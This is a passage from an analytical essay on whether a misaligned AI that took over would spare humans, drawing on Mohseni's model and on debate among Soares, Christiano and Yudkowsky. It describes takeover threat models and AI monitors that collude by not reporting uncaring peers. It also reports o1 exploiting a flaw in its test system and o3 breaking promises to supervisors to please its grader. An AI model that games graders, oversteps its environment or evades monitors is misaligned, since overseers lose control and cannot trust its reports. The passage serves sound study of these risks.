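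The range of care between neglect and adequate provision can be very narrow. By the same equations, an AI with κ = 1,000 and x_h = 0.1 would voluntarily leave people nothing if its care were below 0.990. In this example, an AI 98 percent of the way to perfect care would treat people exactly as an indifferent one would.

These numbers depend on the choice of units, however alarming they sound. If we count the AI's output in thousands, so that a capability of 1,000 becomes 1, the minimum in the third row falls from 0.994 to 0.14, though the AI behaves in exactly the same way. Nobody knows the natural unit for comparing human welfare with whatever an AI might want, so we can't tell from the value of α alone whether the required care is large or small.

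Mohseni defends one claim that holds in any fixed units. If extra resources become more and more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people, the care required approaches 1. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals. When the value of the AI's goal does not grow with its capability, much less care is required. Among the combinations in which the AI was most independent, had the most bargaining power and could do people the most harm, the median care required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

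### Would slight care be enough?

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether an AI that cared only slightly about people would let them live. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* first considers why an AI that didn't care at all might kill them. The AI could use the energy in living things. It might also block out the Sun to collect sunlight, which would freeze the planet, and it might worry that people would build a rival. Soares thinks that getting a very capable AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

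Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's post that the amounts matter. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everybody. Most of what it would lose by sparing people would come from a delay of perhaps a month while it avoided wrecking their habitat. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on many things, including strangers, animals and gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks minds pick up preferences in messy ways, so it would be odd to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that made it.

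In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky points out that a superintelligence wouldn't help people just because doing so would take little from it. Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault can afford to send you that much, but he won't unless he wants to.

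Mohseni's model supports Yudkowsky on this point, since an independent AI that doesn't care about people (α = 0) leaves them nothing, however small the share of resources they need (x_h). Christiano doesn't deny this. His argument is about an AI that cares a little, and for that AI the度 size of the share matters a great deal. If people need a billionth of the resources and κ is 1,000, the minimum care is less than two millionths. If κ is a billion, it is back to 0.61. So the dispute depends on the share people need multiplied by the value the AI could get from everything (κ). Christiano has an estimate of the share, but neither side has a good estimate of κ, and the problem of units makes it hard to say what one would look like.

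The same disagreement comes up in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post that takes a middle position. A commenter objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples one percent of the time. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy, and an AI might want that galaxy more than it wants to spare people. The reply is that slight care should mean being willing to give up a small share of your resources, and that even people who try to do the most good overall wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

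The commenter seems right that caring slightly doesn't automatically lead to giving a little. The AI in Mohseni's model, much like the buyer of peaches, values every unit of resources equally, so it can care considerably and still give nothing. But few people value everything this way. Most give a little to several causes, keep some promises even when it leaves them worse off, and stop wanting more of something once they have plenty. If AI preferences turned out to be similarly mixed, the model would overstate the care required. Whether training produces such preferences is an empirical question that neither side's arguments settle.

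The post also gives a roughly 85 percent chance that AI systems would have at least some small motivation to keep people alive, and a roughly 20 percent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. Including deaths in the takeover itself, it estimates that about half of all living people would die if misaligned AI systems seized power, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. The post makes clear that these are guesses, but they show that someone can accept most of Christiano's argument and still expect several billion deaths.

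Survival is also a much lower standard than Mohseni's, which is whether people would be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that boiled the oceans and kept people in a shelter would count as sparing them. The estimate of a billionth or less is for something closer to bare survival on a habitable Earth, and keeping people free and prosperous could require more.

### An AI that has had enough

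An AI might not have to care about people as much if its goal were bounded, meaning that it could fully achieve it. Mohseni attributes to Matthew Barnett the argument that such an AI would have little reason to harm people whose wants took few resources to satisfy. Mohseni accepts this for people who want only goods and services.

Most people also want to be able to stop an AI or change what it does, and an AI might resist that even if it had plenty of everything. Suppose people give control half the weight in their payoff, and there is a 50 percent chance that they would use full control to correct the AI. An AI that had already achieved its goal completely would need care of at least 0.5 to accept this. If people were certain to correct it, the minimum would rise to 0.67, because the AI would have more to lose. A bounded goal helps because these minimums don't rise with capability, but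 the AI would still have to care about people.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems with modest goals would last. If a company built one that went off into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, it would call that AI a failure and build another. His example of an AI that doesn't give up easily is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer security challenge. When the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer.

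This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but a persistent AI need not have an insatiable goal. As far as anyone could tell, o1 pursued one answer and stopped when it had it. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that selection would favor ambitious AIs. Even if most AI systems had modest goals, one with larger goals would end up with most of the resources, and a modest AI might itself build an ambitious one to do its work.

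### The right kind of care

People would also need the AI to care about the right thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having some humanlike preferences isn't the same as having human values at a low weight. Conservationists might rid nature of parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them first. Or it might grant every wish, including one that destroyed everybody, or hold people to the moral opinions of the 2020s for ever.

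Mohseni models a simpler version of this problem, in which part of the AI's care goes to something unrelated to people's welfare. An AI with care of 0.995 would pass the lower limit of 0.994 at κ = 1,000. If half of that care were misdirected, the AI would behave as if its care were 0.990 and would fall short. In the model, misdirected care is only wasted. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it could do harm, in which case more of it would be worse.

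Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to what others object to. If someone hates the way you are helping her, you try something else, even without a complete theory of her welfare. This seems to describe fairly how decent people treat each other, but it is less reassuring about large institutions. Willowbrook existed to help its residents, yet parents' complaints achieved little until a television report and a lawsuit backed them up.

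Hume imagined people treating much weaker creatures gently without owing them justice. People could expect roughly the same treatment from an AI whose only reason to treat them well was that it cared about them, and they would have no way to make it listen. Hanson's idea of a law shared with robots has the same problem, since somebody must enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. Mohseni points out that the enforcer would be either another AI that cared about people or a constraint built into the AI itself, and both depend on how people had built that AI or constraint.

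### Training an AI to follow norms

Nobody designed the norms that lead voters to pay for disabled orphans, but AI developers can choose what to train for. They could in principle train a system to have norms, an ideology or concern for others. This is an advantage over the historical cases, in which helpless people had to hope that those in power already held the right beliefs.

Some developers are trying to make AI care about people. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to care about the people their actions affect as well as the people they talk to, and not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Its reason for the second request is close to the dependence thesis. People who tried to seize power used to need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, who could refuse. AI could remove that check unless AI systems refuse too.

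Training AI to refuse unlawful orders is an attempt to rebuild legitimacy as a restraint on rulers. Such an AI could do the job of officials who won't obey an illegitimate ruler, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts. But it would protect people only from human rulers who relied on it. An AI that doesn't need people has no officials who could refuse to obey it, unless it depends on other AI systems that care how it treats people.

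Ideology might carry over better, because people have often followed a doctrine against their own interests. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider whether an AI could have what Rawls called a sense of justice, which he thought people need to take part in a fair society. They argue that it wouldn't require the ability to feel. They think today's systems lack a sense of justice and future ones won't develop it by accident, but developers might soon be able to build it deliberately.

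An AI like that would also have claims of its own. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read Rawls as saying that anyone with a sense of justice and an idea of how they want to live is a full member of society. Such an AI might sincerely conclude that people hold far more land than is fair. In an economy run by independent AI, every human would also be in the position of the severely disabled people whom Rawls left for legislators to consider later. A sense of justice that covered only contributors would be of little use to them, so developers would have to build in something closer to Buchanan's view that rights come from people's needs.

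### Does trained behaviour depend on being graded?

Experiments give some idea of how language models behave towards those who can't respond, though most of these experiments used models that are now old. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT play the dictator game and several other games. The chatbots tended to be more generous than most people. Across the games, they behaved roughly as if they gave equal weight to their own payment and the other player's, which would be an α of 0.5 if measured in money. But a chatbot has no use for money, so it gives up nothing by being generous, and its training text is full of descriptions of these games.

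In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Leverage can hardly explain this, since an American company built and controlled the model. The result is a warning that training can produce preferences between groups of people that no developer chose. However, a model's answers to forced choices may not reliably predict what it would do if lives were at stake.

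More worryingly, training may teach an AI to please whoever is scoring it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that cares about people and a model that cares about its score behave the same as long as good behaviour scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

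Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and they taught the other the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool on a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The first copy should keep its promise more often if the model follows its developers, and the second should keep it more often if the model follows the grader.

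They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions leaned towards the grader, the late one far more. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could achieve its goal by falsifying regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues also ran tests on harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. Their choices between users, leaders and the law changed much less, so the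 models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The trend was smaller on two of the four main coding tests, where the evidence was mixed, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The versions they tested also weren't the product OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. They suggest it might not have, because a model that follows its grader could respond to safety training only by learning what the grader rewards in more situations.

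These tests are relevant because a grader can withhold reward and so has leverage over a model in training, although none of them involved powerless people. A model that keeps its promises only when it expects a reward treats people well for the reason the dependence thesis gives, and its good behaviour would be least reliable once nobody could grade it. Human dictators in the laboratory also gave less when nobody could see them, but they still gave something, and the late version of o3 still kept its promise 13 percent of the time when it thought the grader wanted it broken. We don't know whether this remaining good behaviour reflects anything like care.

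### Whether care survives competition

Even if developers built an AI that cared about people in the right way, other systems might displace it. Mohseni compares caring systems, which leave people a share of resources, with uncaring ones, which keep everything. Each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps, but monitors catch some of the uncaring systems and take away part of their resources.

Uncaring systems spread whenever their expected penalty is smaller than the share of resources that caring systems leave to people. Suppose that share is 10 percent. If monitors catch 30 percent of uncaring systems and take half of what those systems have, uncaring systems lose 15 percent on average, so they grow more slowly than caring ones and die out. If monitors catch only 15 percent, the average loss is 7.5 percent and uncaring systems spread.

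If the monitors are also AI systems, the uncaring ones among them won't report anybody. In the example with a 15 percent penalty, uncaring systems then die out only if they make up less than a third of all systems. Above that share, there are too few honest monitors, and the uncaring systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the systems they watch.

Penalties here include anything that takes resources away from an uncaring system, such as a developer retiring it or customers leaving. Breeders have kept dogs friendly this way for thousands of years. The method works as long as someone outside decides which animals or systems to keep, and an AI that people can retire isn't yet fully independent of them.

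Competition would matter much less if keeping people alive took very few resources. Suppose uncaring systems grow at 100 percent a year and caring ones at 90 percent, because they give a tenth away. If nothing penalized the uncaring systems, they would go from 1 percent of all resources to half in about 90 years. If caring systems gave up only a billionth, the same change would take about 9 billion years, twice the age of the Earth, and a tiny penalty on uncaring systems would prevent even that. So the small amount of resources needed to keep people alive makes slight care more likely to last, as well as more likely to be enough.

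But a sacrifice that is tiny for AI systems as a whole can be ruinous for one of them. Suppose AI-run industry doubled in size every month. A system that waited a month to keep the Earth habitable would then be half the size of a rival that hadn't waited. If the two were at war, that difference could decide the outcome. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists an industrial race as a case in which a small motivation to spare people wouldn't be enough. If the AI systems could enforce an agreement to spare people, they would avoid this problem, and each would give up almost nothing.

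Without such an agreement, caring systems might also leave the giving to one another, because if one AI supports people, every other AI that cares about them gets what it wants without giving anything. In Mohseni's model, the most caring systems give the most and therefore grow the least. As long as one system with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to x_h or below, so a single very kind AI can't keep people comfortable forever if others are outgrowing it.

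Human norms may have begun in mutual need among hunter-gatherers, and they have survived a good deal of competition. People today support others who will never repay anyone, so a norm can outlast the need that produced it and extend to more people. Christiano finds this encouraging. Nobody designed people to be kind, yet they came to care a little about strangers and animals that could do nothing for them. AI developers are at least trying to make their models kind, and the models learn from text written by people who mostly approve of kindness.

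This is only one example, and conditions were favourable. People who help an orphan still need each other, so a person known to be cruel to her may lose friends, customers or votes. This gives kind people some protection against being outcompeted by cruel ones. AI systems might need one another in the same way, but that would protect people only if the systems thought worse of one another for mistreating people, not just for mistreating other AI systems. Needing one another does not guarantee this, since white southerners kept strict norms of honesty and hospitality among themselves for generations while they enslaved their neighbours.
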